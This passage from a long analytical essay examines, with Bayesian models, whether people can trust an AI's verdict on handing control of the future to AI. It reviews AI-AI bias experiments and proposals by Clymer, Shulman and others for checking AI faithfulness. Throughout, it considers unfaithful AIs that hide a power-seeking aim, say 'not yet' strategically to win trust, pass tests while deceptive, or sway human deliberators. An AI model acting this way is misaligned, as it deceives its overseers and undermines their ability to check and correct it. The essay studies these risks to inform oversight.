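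People then ask the AI whether AI succession should go ahead. A faithful AI says yes with probability 0.9 if the successor would be good and 0.1 if it would be bad. It is sometimes wrong because human reflection can be mistaken too. An unfaithful AI says yes with probability u, whatever the successor would be like. Suppose first that u is 0.9, so an unfaithful AI nearly always says yes.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with 1,000 imagined cases.

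| The AI and the successor | Cases | AI says yes | AI says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful AI, good successor | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Faithful AI, bad successor | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Unfaithful AI, good successor | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Unfaithful AI, bad successor | 200 | 180 | 20 |

The AI says yes in 660 cases. The successor is good in 450 of them, so a yes raises S from 0.5 to about 0.68. The AI is faithful in 300 of them, so a yes also lowers F from 0.6 to about 0.45. The AI says no in the other 340 cases. The successor is good in 50 of them and the AI is faithful in 300, so a no lowers S to about 0.15 and raises F to about 0.88.

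For other values of u, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives:

P(S | yes) = (0.54 + 0.4u) / (0.6 + 0.8u)

P(F | yes) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4u)

P(S | no) = (0.46 − 0.4u) / (1.4 − 0.8u)

P(F | no) = 0.3 / (0.7 − 0.4u)

If u is 0.5, an unfaithful AI's answer is no more informative than a coin toss. A yes then raises S to 0.74. It leaves F at 0.6 because faithful and unfaithful AIs are equally likely to say yes.

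When u is 0.9, a yes leaves people thinking that the AI is probably unfaithful, yet more confident in succession than before they asked. This is possible because, in this model, an unfaithful AI's yes isn't evidence either way. The increase in confidence comes entirely from the remaining chance that the AI is faithful.

So people can learn something from an AI's verdict without first settling whether the AI is faithful. But they need some reason to think it might be, as premise 2 of the circularity argument requires. If they had started with F at 0.1, a yes would have raised S only from 0.50 to 0.52. With F at zero, it wouldn't have changed S.

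Even a yes from a trustworthy AI might not justify a handover. In the earlier example where a bad successor was worth minus 100, a handover needed a chance of success of about 0.92. A yes from an AI that people knew to be faithful would bring S only to 0.9. S falls short because human reflection might itself reach the wrong answer, and a better test of the AI wouldn't remove that possibility.

### When the AI argues against its own interest

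An estate agent who advises against buying a house is more believable than one who recommends it. Similarly, when u is 0.9 in the model, a no from the AI is stronger evidence than a yes. A no is 5.8 times as likely if the successor would be bad as if it would be good, while a yes is only about 2.1 times as likely if the successor would be good as if it would be bad. Unfaithful AIs rarely say no, so a no has probably come from a faithful one.

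This is mildly reassuring, because an AI that wants to inherit control could talk people out of succession more easily than into it. But the AI may know this too, and if it expects people to ask again in ten years, it could say "not yet", accepting a delay to gain a good deal of trust. If unfaithful AIs did this often enough to lower u from 0.9 to 0.5, a no would leave F at 0.6 but still lower S to 0.26.

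People could therefore reasonably act on an AI's verdict against succession, since waiting is easier to reverse than succession. But they should be careful about letting that verdict increase their trust in a later verdict in favor.

### Asking the same AI again

The model is a version of one that Bovens and Hartmann developed for scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002). Their model applies equally well to witnesses. A source is either fully reliable or a randomizer, which gives positive reports with a fixed probability whatever the facts are. The source reports on a test consequence, which is something more likely to be true if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the successor would be good, and the test consequence is that humans would approve of succession after reflecting. A faithful AI reports correctly whether they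 would approve.

Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second positive report about the same consequence always adds some support, whether it comes from the same source or a new one. But with u at 0.9, a second yes from the same AI raises S only from 0.68 to 0.69, while a yes from another AI whose faithfulness doesn't depend on the first one's raises it to 0.80. Two AIs that learned from much the same data wouldn't be independent in this way, so their agreement would raise S by less.

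Two positive reports sometimes support a hypothesis more when they come from one source than when they come from two. If r is the initial trust in each source and a is the chance that an unreliable one says yes, two sources give more support when 1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is above zero. In the succession example it is 0.92. But Bovens and Hartmann also give a case in which a and r are both 0.2. Two positive reports from one source then raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.80, while one from each of two sources raises it only to 0.77. An unreliable source that answers at random and seldom says yes is unlikely to say it twice, so a second yes from the same source is good evidence that the source is reliable.

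Even the rise to 0.69 is too large if the AI has a hidden aim. The calculation assumes that an unfaithful AI chooses its answer afresh each time. Such an AI would have a 65 per cent chance of saying no at least once in ten attempts, so ten yeses in a row would raise S to 0.77. But an AI that wanted power would presumably say yes every time. If both kinds of AI repeat their first answer, S stays at 0.68 however often people ask. Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* identifies treating unreliable sources as randomizers as a limitation of the original model. This limitation matters here because the unfaithful AIs people fear most are the least likely to answer at random.

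Asking the AI different questions can reduce confidence in succession. Suppose people ask whether the successor would return power whenever humans wanted it back, and whether it would end hunger within a year. The true answer to each question is yes with probability 0.3 if the successor is good and 0.1 if it is bad. An unfaithful AI says yes to either question with probability 0.9. After the first yes, S rises from 0.5 to 0.56. After the second, S falls to 0.53 and F to 0.08. A true yes to either question would be evidence that the successor is good, but two unlikely yeses suggest that the AI usually says yes whatever the truth is.

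People could also make the mistake of treating every answer as new evidence. After the first yes, F and S are no longer independent, because S is much more likely if the AI is faithful than if it isn't. If people forget this, take 0.45 for F and 0.68 for S as new starting points, and keep asking the same question, they will put S at 0.78 after the second yes and 0.91 after the fifth. By then F will have fallen to 0.27, so they will be almost sure that the verdict is right while believing that the AI that gave it is probably unfaithful. If the AI was only repeating itself, they have learned nothing since its first answer.

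### Trusting an AI because its claims sound plausible

People seem to trust a source less when it says something they find unlikely. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust and found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of it. Lowering trust in this way is often sensible. If a stranger tells you something very implausible about the local supermarket, his directions are probably unreliable too.

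It works less well when people consult an AI to find out whether their own opinions are right. A sceptic might give S a probability of 0.1 and an enthusiast 0.9. Both start with F at 0.6 and think an unfaithful AI would be equally likely to say yes or no. When the AI says yes, the sceptic's trust in it falls to 0.35 and the enthusiast's rises to 0.71. Both have reasoned correctly from their starting points, but their new levels of trust mainly reflect their earlier views on succession.

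The enthusiast and the sceptic may then disagree more about other questions. If they ask the AI whether digital minds should be able to vote, the enthusiast will give its answer more weight than the sceptic. Henderson and Gebharter use a Bayesian model in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* to show that different initial trust in a source can push people's opinions apart. This can happen even if people's views on the question don't affect how they interpret the evidence.

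Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to compare two ways of judging a source. People can check its past claims against what happened, as they could with an AI that predicted votes. Or they can compare its claims with what they already believe, which is called expectation-based updating. The simulated agents received ten reports from one source and revised both their belief and their trust in the source after each report.

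Revising trust in this way helped surprisingly little. Agents that started with an open mind about the hypothesis were about as accurate as agents that kept their trust fixed at two-thirds. If a source consistently said the opposite of the truth, agents that began by mildly trusting it didn't discover this. Its early reports changed what they believed, and its later reports seemed plausible because they matched the early ones.

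Merdes (2018) concludes in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* that the strategy fails systematically under unfavourable conditions, but can beat a fixed guess about reliability if people's background knowledge is accurate enough. For succession, the background knowledge needed is about what a good future looks like, which is what people hoped to learn from the reflection. In Aristotle's Athens, a faithful AI that condemned slavery would have lost people's trust because it contradicted what they already believed.

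### Do AIs favour AIs?

Much depends on u, and little is known about it. To measure it directly, researchers would need AIs they already knew to be unfaithful. The closest experiments test whether AI systems favour work by other AIs in ordinary choices.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, paired a human-written description with one written by a language model for each of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. They then asked five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to buy. The prompts didn't say who had written each description.

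A preference for AI-written text might only show that the AI writes better. To check this, Laurito and colleagues asked 13 human research assistants to choose between the same kinds of pairs, again without telling them who wrote what. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the item with the AI-written description.

| Item | AI that wrote the description | Chosen by humans | Chosen by language models |
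|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36 | 89 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61 | 78 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58 | 70 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29 | 66 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49 | 60 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57 | 56 |

Models chose the AI-described item more often than humans did in five of the six comparisons. For products, humans usually chose the human-written advertisement, while the models overwhelmingly preferred the AI's. But only six human assistants judged each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call their human test preliminary. They also can't say whether the models respond to something distinctive about AI prose or to the absence of clues about a human writer's class, race or nationality.

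Some models also tended to choose whichever description came first. GPT-4 did so for about 73 per cent of film pairs. The researchers therefore showed every pair in both orders, but a strong preference for the first item can still hide part of a preference for AI. In their example, a model that picks the first item 80 per cent of the time regardless of content, and otherwise chooses the AI's text nine times out of ten, would appear to prefer AI text only 58 per cent of the time. Anyone asking an AI to choose between human rule and AI succession should at least present the options in both orders.

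TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* describes a more recent working paper by Jiannan Xu, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland. Xu found that models screening job applicants may prefer résumés they generated to those written by humans or by competing AI systems. Preferring its own work to a competing system's is a bias toward the model itself rather than toward AI in general. If such a bias extended to succession, the model might approve a successor descended from itself and reject one from another company.

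These experiments are weak evidence about a verdict on succession. Preferring an AI's description of a film is very different from judging that AI should run the world, and the choice of film had no consequences for the models. The bias was also inconsistent across the tasks in the table, where the gap between models and humans ranged from 53 percentage points for GPT-4's product descriptions to minus 1 for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The models that Laurito and colleagues tested are several generations old, and companies may train newer ones specifically on how to answer questions about AI and power.

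The findings may matter more for how a reflecting AI reads others' arguments. Suppose it weighs 10,000 essays on succession, some by humans and some by AIs. If it finds AI prose more convincing, and the AI-written essays tend to favour succession, it could lean towards succession without wanting power for anyone, and would then be less faithful than it seemed.

### An AI trained to please humans

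Training might instead make an unfaithful AI more likely to say no, for example by rewarding it for reassuring nervous customers. If u were 0.1, a yes would be more informative than a no, as the table shows.

| Chance that an unfaithful AI says yes | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | S is 0.68, F is 0.45 | S is 0.15, F is 0.88 |
| 0.5 | S is 0.74, F is 0.60 | S is 0.26, F is 0.60 |
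| 0.1 | S is 0.85, F is 0.88 | S is 0.32, F is 0.45 |

The answer that pleases people also depends on who is asking. A flattering AI might endorse succession at Faggella's symposium for supporters of a worthy successor and oppose it before a committee of worried legislators. In either case, an answer the audience didn't want would deserve more weight.

People who have no idea which way an unfaithful AI would lean can still use the model. Suppose they think u is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Only the average matters for a single answer, so they should reason as if u were 0.5. A yes would raise S to 0.74, and neither answer would change their trust in the AI.

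They would do better to find out how the AI's developer trained it. If training had rewarded the AI for saying that humans should stay in charge, they could give less weight to a no and more to a yes. But with u at 0.1, a yes would still raise S only to 0.85, below the 0.92 they would need if a bad successor were worth minus 100.

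## Evidence of faithfulness that does not come from the AI's own word

People could try to raise their trust in an AI before asking it for a verdict. For this they need independent evidence, meaning evidence of faithfulness that should count even for someone who doesn't yet trust the AI. Such evidence is easy to get for a weather forecaster. If she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days, even people who know no meteorology can check whether it rained on about 70 of them. Nobody can check by simple observation whether AI succession would be good.

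### The credentials problem

Philosophers have long asked how anyone could recognise a moral expert. On a common definition, used by Sarah McGrath and others, a moral expert is someone significantly more reliable than the average person about moral questions. Michael Cholbi argues in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007) that even if such people exist, the rest of us can't identify them. Only non-experts need someone else's moral expertise, but they don't know enough to tell whether advice about a complicated case is correct, so they can't tell whether the adviser is an expert.

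*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority think that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they disagree about what it consists of. They are also vouching for their own profession. Even if they are right, Cholbi's problem remains, because moral experts can exist without anyone being able to identify them.

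The problem gets worse if moral experts need to know the best moral theory. Cholbi argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) that this knowledge is at least part of moral expertise, and that experts can't properly advise others without it. If so, someone choosing between a totalist AI and one that holds a critical-level view would have to know which theory was better before knowing which AI to ask.

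*Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* takes a more practical view of the ethicists who advise hospitals. Whatever theory they hold, they agree that patients who can make decisions may refuse all treatment, and much of their uncertainty is about facts, such as whether someone is in pain. On this view, they can be competent without settling which theory is right. That seems right for hospitals, where an outsider could test an AI against practices that nearly everyone accepts, but there are no accepted practices for handing the world over to AI.

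When a hospital patient can't decide for herself, a relative or friend may act as her surrogate, whose role is to "speak the patient's voice". A good surrogate needs to know what the patient would say, but not whether the patient's values are correct. Someone can check the surrogate's answers by asking the patient if she wakes up. A faithful AI has much the same job, so it may be easier to check than a moral expert.

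### Checking an AI against real deliberation

Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point in *Can AI do philosophy?*, arguing that if moral truths depend on what people would care about under certain conditions, an AI could find them more easily, because what people would care about is verifiable. This is true of conditions that somebody can arrange. Suppose 300 people spend a fortnight debating whether a company may delete an AI companion that a widow has talked to every day for ten years. Before they start, an AI makes a sealed prediction of how they will vote. After the vote, anyone can compare the prediction with the result.

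The AI must stay out of the debate. If it spent the fortnight answering the participants' questions, it could make its prediction come true by persuading them, and a perfect score would then be a reason to suspect that it had done so.

Organisers could also vary the length of the debates to measure how fast the AI's accuracy falls as people reflect for longer. It might, for example, predict 95 per cent of the votes correctly after two weeks of debate but only 80 per cent after a year. They could also ask an AI that had read nothing written after 1750 to predict what Britons would think of the slave trade a century later, and historians could mark the answer. This test would be imperfect, because war, fashion and self-interest also changed people's opinions, and those people might not accept such influences as conditions for good reflection.

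These tests would provide independent evidence on moral questions without requiring agreement about which answers are right. But they can't cover a debate that lasts a thousand years, or one whose participants are far more intelligent than anyone alive.

### How much a passed test is worth

The value of a test depends on how often an unfaithful AI would pass it. Let F again be the claim that the AI is faithful, with a probability of 0.6 before testing. Suppose a faithful AI passes with probability 0.95 and an unfaithful one with probability 0.5. After a pass,

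P(F | pass) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.57 / 0.77 ≈ 0.74.

A failure would lower F to about 0.13. But if an unfaithful AI is also capable enough to pass with probability 0.95, a pass leaves F unchanged at 0.6, however difficult the test was. Predicting two weeks of debate mostly tests ability, so an AI with a hidden aim could do it well and would have a strong reason to.

People won't know which kind of unfaithful AI they might have. Suppose they think there is a 0.3 probability that it is unfaithful and clumsy, so that it passes each test half the time, and a 0.1 probability that it is unfaithful and capable. The table shows how these probabilities change if the AI keeps passing tests whose results are otherwise independent.

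| Tests passed in a row | Faithful | Unfaithful and clumsy | Unfaithful and capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.86 | less than 0.01 | 0.14 |

Testing nearly eliminates the possibility of a clumsy unfaithful AI. But F can never rise above about 0.86, because a faithful AI and a capable unfaithful one pass equally often, so the odds between them stay at six to one. Ruling out the clumsy kind even slightly raises the probability that the AI is a capable unfaithful one. In the earlier model, where an unfaithful AI says yes nine times in ten, a yes on succession would raise the probability of a good successor to about 0.81 with this testing and 0.68 without it. Both are below the 0.92 needed for a handover that risked a very bad future.

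One test of a different kind could give stronger evidence of faithfulness than any number of these. If it detected half of the capable unfaithful AIs and 95 per cent of the faithful ones still passed, a single pass after the other ten would raise F to about 0.92. For such a test to work, the AI would probably have to believe that it could gain by lying and get away with it. Researchers could measure the detection rate by training some AIs to hide an aim and then testing them, although an AI that had acquired its aim by accident might hide it differently.

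### Why behaviour does not reveal values

A mathematical result suggests that better tests alone would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine that watches a person and tries to work out what she wants. Her policy π is her complete pattern of behaviour. Her reward function R describes what she wants, and her planner p, which contains all her biases, turns R into behaviour, so p(R) = π.

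Even with perfect knowledge of a person's policy π, a machine can't infer their reward function R from it, because every possible reward function leads to π under some planner. The proof is short, since one such planner ignores what the person wants and always produces π.

Suppose a donor gives £20 to save a thousand birds and would give the same £20 to save a million. Two different explanations fit these donations. She may care about every bird but reason badly because she can't picture large numbers, or she may reason perfectly and want only to do her bit for birds, however many she saves.

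Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't help a machine infer what she wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any could be. For example, the person might want nothing and just behave as she does, or wish only to do whatever she does, or dislike everything she does and always pick the action she dislikes most. For any sensible explanation, there is also one of similar complexity in which she wants the exact opposite and consistently acts against her own wishes. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

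The machine therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and nobody can derive these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that they already share many of these assumptions.

An AI that works out human values from human behaviour has to decide which behaviour to count as a mistake. One AI might treat the donor's £20 as a bias and conclude that a trillion digital minds matter a trillion times as much as one. Another might treat it as her considered view. Both could predict her donations perfectly. People could reduce this ambiguity by asking donors what they thought after a fortnight's reflection, but they would need the same kind of assumption to decide whether the reflection had corrected the donors or confused them.

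The result also seems to apply to inferring an AI's values. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about humans, but their proof works for any agent. An AI that answers every test question honestly may want to be faithful, or it may want power and expect honesty to help it get there. With people, we can rely on shared assumptions, such as that someone who screams when she is burned doesn't enjoy it. Those assumptions come from long experience of creatures like ourselves, so they are less secure for an AI.

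This matters less for a simulator, which only has to answer accurately. But people have seen only its answers to test questions, and whether it will be as honest about succession may well depend on its goals.

The result concerns only behaviour, so research into an AI's internal workings could add evidence. If researchers found that an AI always calculated how an answer would affect its own power before giving it, that would be a warning that no list of correct answers could provide. They would still have to assume that the calculation influenced the answer.

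### Shulman's plan

An AI's success on questions that people can check might be another source of independent evidence. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman and calls it arguably the most promising one for getting AI to do philosophy. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. One might give heavy weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might favor general principles, or put simplicity ahead of fitting all the data. People would see which AI did best in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust it on questions that nobody can check.

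This avoids the credentials problem if good reasoning is much the same across subjects, since a person who knows no philosophy can still score forecasts. Evolution gives some reason for optimism. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, not for good philosophy, yet we seem to know things that no observation can confirm, such as that stars still exist after they move out of sight forever. A general ability that developed because it solved practical problems turned out to work on other problems too.

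Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the plan might fail. Success on checkable questions may come mainly from finding simple theories that fit the data, and that method may not work for morality. If the AI that does best at physics is the one with the strongest preference for simple theories, the same preference might lead it to totalism in ethics, because adding up welfare is about as simple as a moral theory can be. It might then recommend replacing ten billion very happy people with a vast number whose lives were barely worth living. Most people would want a better reason to accept that recommendation than the AI's record in physics.

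The other concession is more damaging. An AI may need the right intuitions to reach the right moral view, and good reasoning might only make its views more consistent with the intuitions it started with. Two AIs could reason equally well, but only one might start with the intuition that creating a new happy life makes the world better. They would get the same score on every checkable question, such as those about planets and proteins, and still disagree about whether AI should succeed humanity.

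Bentham's Bulldog replies that training a superintelligence may also produce accurate starting intuitions. Human intuitions often go wrong because of known biases, such as neglecting the size of a problem we can't picture, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't have them. But people disagree about whether indifference to numbers, like the bird donor's, is a bias or a value, and an AI without it might be more consistent than humans but less faithful to them.

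Shulman's plan would therefore give better evidence that an AI reasons well than that it is faithful. It could still usefully rule out AIs that reason badly, since a faithful AI also has to follow long arguments correctly. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

### Agreement among differently built AIs

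Bentham's Bulldog also suggests checking whether AIs with different constitutions, or from different training programmes, reach the same conclusion. Agreement would be evidence that they are tracking the truth, so people could trust them where they agree and hold back elsewhere.

How strongly agreement among AIs supports an answer depends on why they agree. Suppose five AIs each have a 70 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and people start with no view. If the AIs' errors are independent and all five say yes, the probability that yes is correct is nearly 99 per cent. If all five are repeating something they learned from the same source, the probability is 70 per cent, the same as with one AI. Even a one-in-ten chance that they are all repeating the same source lowers the probability from nearly 99 per cent to about 87 per cent.

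AIs that learned from much the same human writing could easily share a mistake. Their developers may also train them in similar ways. A summary of a Forethought podcast episode raises the worry that selecting against moral conclusions that humans find weird could lock in something mediocre. If every company penalised its AI for saying that insects might matter, all the AIs would agree that insects don't matter, but their agreement would be evidence of how the companies trained them, not of whether insects matter.

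Making the AIs more different from one another would only partly solve the problem, because learning from human writing is probably also how they pick up human intuitions, such as that intense, pointless pain is bad. An AI that had never read anything by a human would be much more independent of the others, but there would be little reason to expect it to know what humans value. To be faithful, the AIs all need to learn from humans, and that makes it harder to tell whether they agree because they have understood people or because they have copied the same errors.

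Developers could get stronger evidence by training each AI on different human writing. One might learn mostly from Chinese texts, one from Arabic and one from English, with a different team designing each AI's training. If all three predicted that humanity would refuse to hand over power, their agreement would be more convincing than agreement among three versions of the same model. But people who fear that capable AIs would hide their aims should still be cautious, because three AIs that each wanted power could independently recommend succession.

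Disagreement between AIs is often easier to use as evidence than agreement. If two AIs claim to report what humanity would conclude, and one says yes while the other says no, people can know that at least one is wrong without trusting either.

### Must people understand philosophy before they trust AI with it?

Much of this depends on whether philosophy works like other subjects. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a forum post from April 2026, contrasts two views. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, with methods that aren't starkly different from those of other sciences. He also thinks it advances more through small contributions from thousands of researchers than through flashes of genius. If he is right, AIs that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too, and Shulman's plan looks much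 better.

Wei Dai doubts this, because people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and the methods look different on the surface. Dai would therefore find it suspicious if the same AI techniques suited both. The post tentatively supports Dai's view. One of its commenters points out that logic and set theory give a formal account of mathematics. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method for weighing every possible hypothesis by its simplicity and its fit with the evidence, does something similar for science. Both accounts are imperfect, but philosophy has no comparable account.

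Metaphilosophy, which Forethought discussed with Dai in 2026, might supply a standard for checking an AI's reasoning. In forum comments, Dai has called it "enormously risky" to go through the transition to advanced AI without either solving metaphilosophy or making AIs that can reach correct philosophical conclusions on their own, even if the AIs accept correction. The second alternative would still require people to recognise that an AI had this ability, which is the credentials problem again. An explicit account of good philosophical reasoning would help because people could check whether an AI followed it.

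This evidence may take a long time to get. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Wei Dai reports taking up the subject at about 35, having made little progress alone by 45, and knowing of almost nobody else working on it. An acquaintance of Dai's expects to avoid the problem by copying human minds into computers and leaving the philosophy to the copies. That would remove much of the worry about faithfulness, since the copies would start out with human values, but it requires a technology that nobody has. In a more recent post, Dai says some AI risks probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. One of these risks is manipulation by AI, and defending against it may require solving metaphilosophy.

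A reply to Dai's 2023 post suggests that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and Dai accepts that this is possible. Another participant concludes that if no method is correct, people can't ask an AI to discover the correct one, so they have to decide which methods they endorse before they delegate to anything smarter than themselves. On this view, an AI that used a method people had never endorsed would be unfaithful even if its reasoning were brilliant.

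Dai's standard may still be too high for many uses. Mathematicians proved theorems reliably for two thousand years before anyone formalised set theory, so a subject can be trustworthy before anyone can say exactly how it works. But mathematicians could check one another's proofs, whereas philosophers rarely agree that an argument is finished. Both Dai and Bentham's Bulldog observe that AI might make fast progress in philosophy because it wouldn't have to wait for experiments. Without experiments, though, a mistake the AI made in its first week could go unnoticed through the next thousand years of argument.

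## Passing trust from one generation of AI to the next

People could start with an AI limited enough for them to check, use it to check a slightly more capable one, and repeat this until they had an AI that could answer questions they can't. They would never have to judge an AI far more capable than they are, and they could justify the little trust they needed at the start.

Unlike Roxanne's reasoning about her fuel gauge, this isn't circular, because each AI answers to an earlier one and the first answers to humans. But if the fourth AI is unfaithful, its approval of the fifth is worthless, and so is the fifth's approval of the sixth.

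### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog calls one such plan the escalating ladder. Human philosophers design tests of philosophical skill, and developers use the results to improve their AIs until the best are somewhat better at philosophy than most of their examiners. Those AIs examine the next generation, which examines the one after that. In each round, the examiners improve their successors as far as the examiners can still assess them. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models above most undergraduates but below PhD students, so humans could comfortably examine the first few generations.

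The plan works only if judging philosophy is easier than doing it at every level, including levels no human has reached. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this advantage might run out, but would be a bit surprised if it stopped abruptly.

The examiners are supposed to mark the reasoning and ignore the conclusion, unless the conclusion is so absurd that something must have gone badly wrong, such as that the Earth is flat. This exception is hard to apply in ethics. In Aristotle's Athens, the claim that slavery is wrong might have seemed just as absurd. Examiners need the exception to reject skilful arguments from terrible premises, but if they use it freely, they will pass on their own prejudices.

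If each generation of AI examines the next for skill, faithfulness to human values could disappear without any AI failing an examination. Suppose humans would conclude, after long reflection, that people who already exist have a special claim on the future's resources. Each generation of AI gives this claim 10 per cent less weight than the one before, and its examiners find the arguments for the change reasonable. After twenty generations the claim has about 12 per cent of its original weight, although no examiner saw a change large enough to worry about.

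### Clymer on passing the buck

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer described three ways for developers to "pass the buck" to AI. They could build an AI that finishes the whole job of making superintelligence safe. They could build one that hands the job to a more capable AI, which may hand it on again. Or they could build an adviser and ask it whether they should trust it with either task.

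Asking the adviser about itself is self-verification if people accept its answer without checking it. Clymer suggests that the adviser could also run experiments and show people the results. He says developers still shouldn't rely on this method alone, because even if the adviser is honest and has excellent judgement, they may not know what it should consider before it answers. They therefore need some understanding of the job themselves. That is a reasonable requirement for a research project, but much of what people would need to understand about succession is what they hoped the reflection would teach them.

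Clymer considers a handover justified if the AIs are more capable than the people they replace and at least as trustworthy. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish. He argues that an AI that behaved well in tests similar to the real work would be unlikely to change once that work began, unless it had been pretending.

One critic answered with the example of a kind, well-behaved musician who is put in charge of the economy and manages it disastrously. His kindness is real, but he lacks a skill that his old life didn't require. Good judgement about unfamiliar moral problems may be a similar skill, and an honest AI could lack it. The objection is especially strong for succession, because no test people could run beforehand would resemble it very closely.

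### Simulated researchers

In one version of Clymer's plan, an AI imitates particular members of a developer's research staff. The imitations do the equivalent of several years' work on whether to trust another system. They conclude that the developer should trust it and that further work probably wouldn't change their minds. If the imitations are faithful, the developer should accept this conclusion, because its own staff would have reached it too. Clymer's follow-up, *Training AI to do alignment research*, adds that trusting faithful imitations is by definition at least as good as trusting the people they imitate.

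The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on whether the "if" condition is true. People can check an imitation of an afternoon's work by giving the same task to the real researcher. To check ten years' work this way, they would have to wait ten years, which the plan was meant to avoid.

Clymer's answer is to lengthen the imitation gradually. Many copies of an AI that faithfully imitates three months of somebody's work could together build and check one that imitates six months' work. Copies of that second AI could then build one that imitates a year's work. Twelve doublings, none of them a large leap, would extend three months to about a thousand years, long enough for some versions of the long reflection.

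Another critic doubted that the copies could do this, because some thinking has to happen in order. Ten readers who each get one chapter of a novel can't easily say whether the ending makes sense. Philosophy often seems to work this way, since a person's view in the sixth month may depend on having thought about an idea for the previous five. The copies could leave notes for one another, but reading about how another copy changed its mind wouldn't necessarily change the reader's.

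*Training AI to do alignment research* attributes a more general objection, "garbage in, garbage out", to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth. The objection is that people who don't know how to do a task will reward answers that match their own mistakes, so the AI will learn those mistakes. In reply, Clymer proposes rewarding AIs for how well they revise their beliefs, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinion, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment rather than whether to legalise guns. Developers could then withhold all research published after 2020 from the AIs and see whether they rediscover its main results.

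That would be good independent evidence that an AI can improve on what its graders believed. But it covers only findings that humans later confirmed, and there are none yet on whether AI should succeed humanity.

### When do steps help?

Suppose each step in a chain has a 98 per cent chance of preserving faithfulness, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. The chance that all of the first twenty steps preserve it is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, each step would need about a 99.7 per cent chance.

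Taking smaller steps lowers the total risk only if the risk of each step falls faster than its size. If halving the size of a step also halves its risk, forty steps at 0.99 give about 0.67 again. If halving the size cuts the risk to a quarter, forty steps at 0.995 give about 0.82. Clymer himself asks whether dividing a large change into small ones merely hides the problem.

He hopes that AIs will correct errors along the way. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a gentle push and leaves the bowl only after a hard one. A second model can represent this. Let e(n) be the share of important moral questions on which generation n departs from what humans would conclude. Each generation inherits the errors of the last, multiplied by some factor r, and adds a few of its own:

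e(n+1) = r·e(n) + 0.01

Each generation removes some of the errors it inherits if r is below 1 and magnifies them if r is above 1. With r = 0.8, an error that starts at 0.05 stays at 0.05, because each generation removes 0.01 and adds 0.01. With r = 1.1, the same starting error grows to about 0.91 after twenty steps. The table also gives the error after twenty steps for other starting points.

| r | Starting error 0.01 | Starting error 0.05 | Starting error 0.30 |
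|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 1, by step 11 |

The correction rate matters far more than the quality of the first AI. When r is 0.8, an AI that starts out wrong on 30 per cent of questions has descendants about as good as those of an AI wrong on 1 per cent. When r is 1.1, even the better AI's descendants end up wrong about most things. So people could build up a little justified trust in steps, but only if they had reason to think r was below 1.

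### The basin of good deference

Greenblatt and Stastny express a similar hope in their Redwood Research essay. They define AIs as being in the "basin of good deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. The first AIs would only have to be good enough to improve the next generation without causing a disaster in the meantime.

The simple model leaves out the edge of the basin. Suppose r is 0.8 when the error is below 0.2 and 1.1 when it is higher, perhaps because a badly mistaken AI no longer recognises its mistakes. The descendants of an AI that starts with an error of 0.19 then settle near 0.05, while those of an AI that starts at 0.21 are wrong about everything within 14 steps. People would need to know which side of the edge their AI was on, and a test might easily fail to distinguish 0.19 from 0.21.

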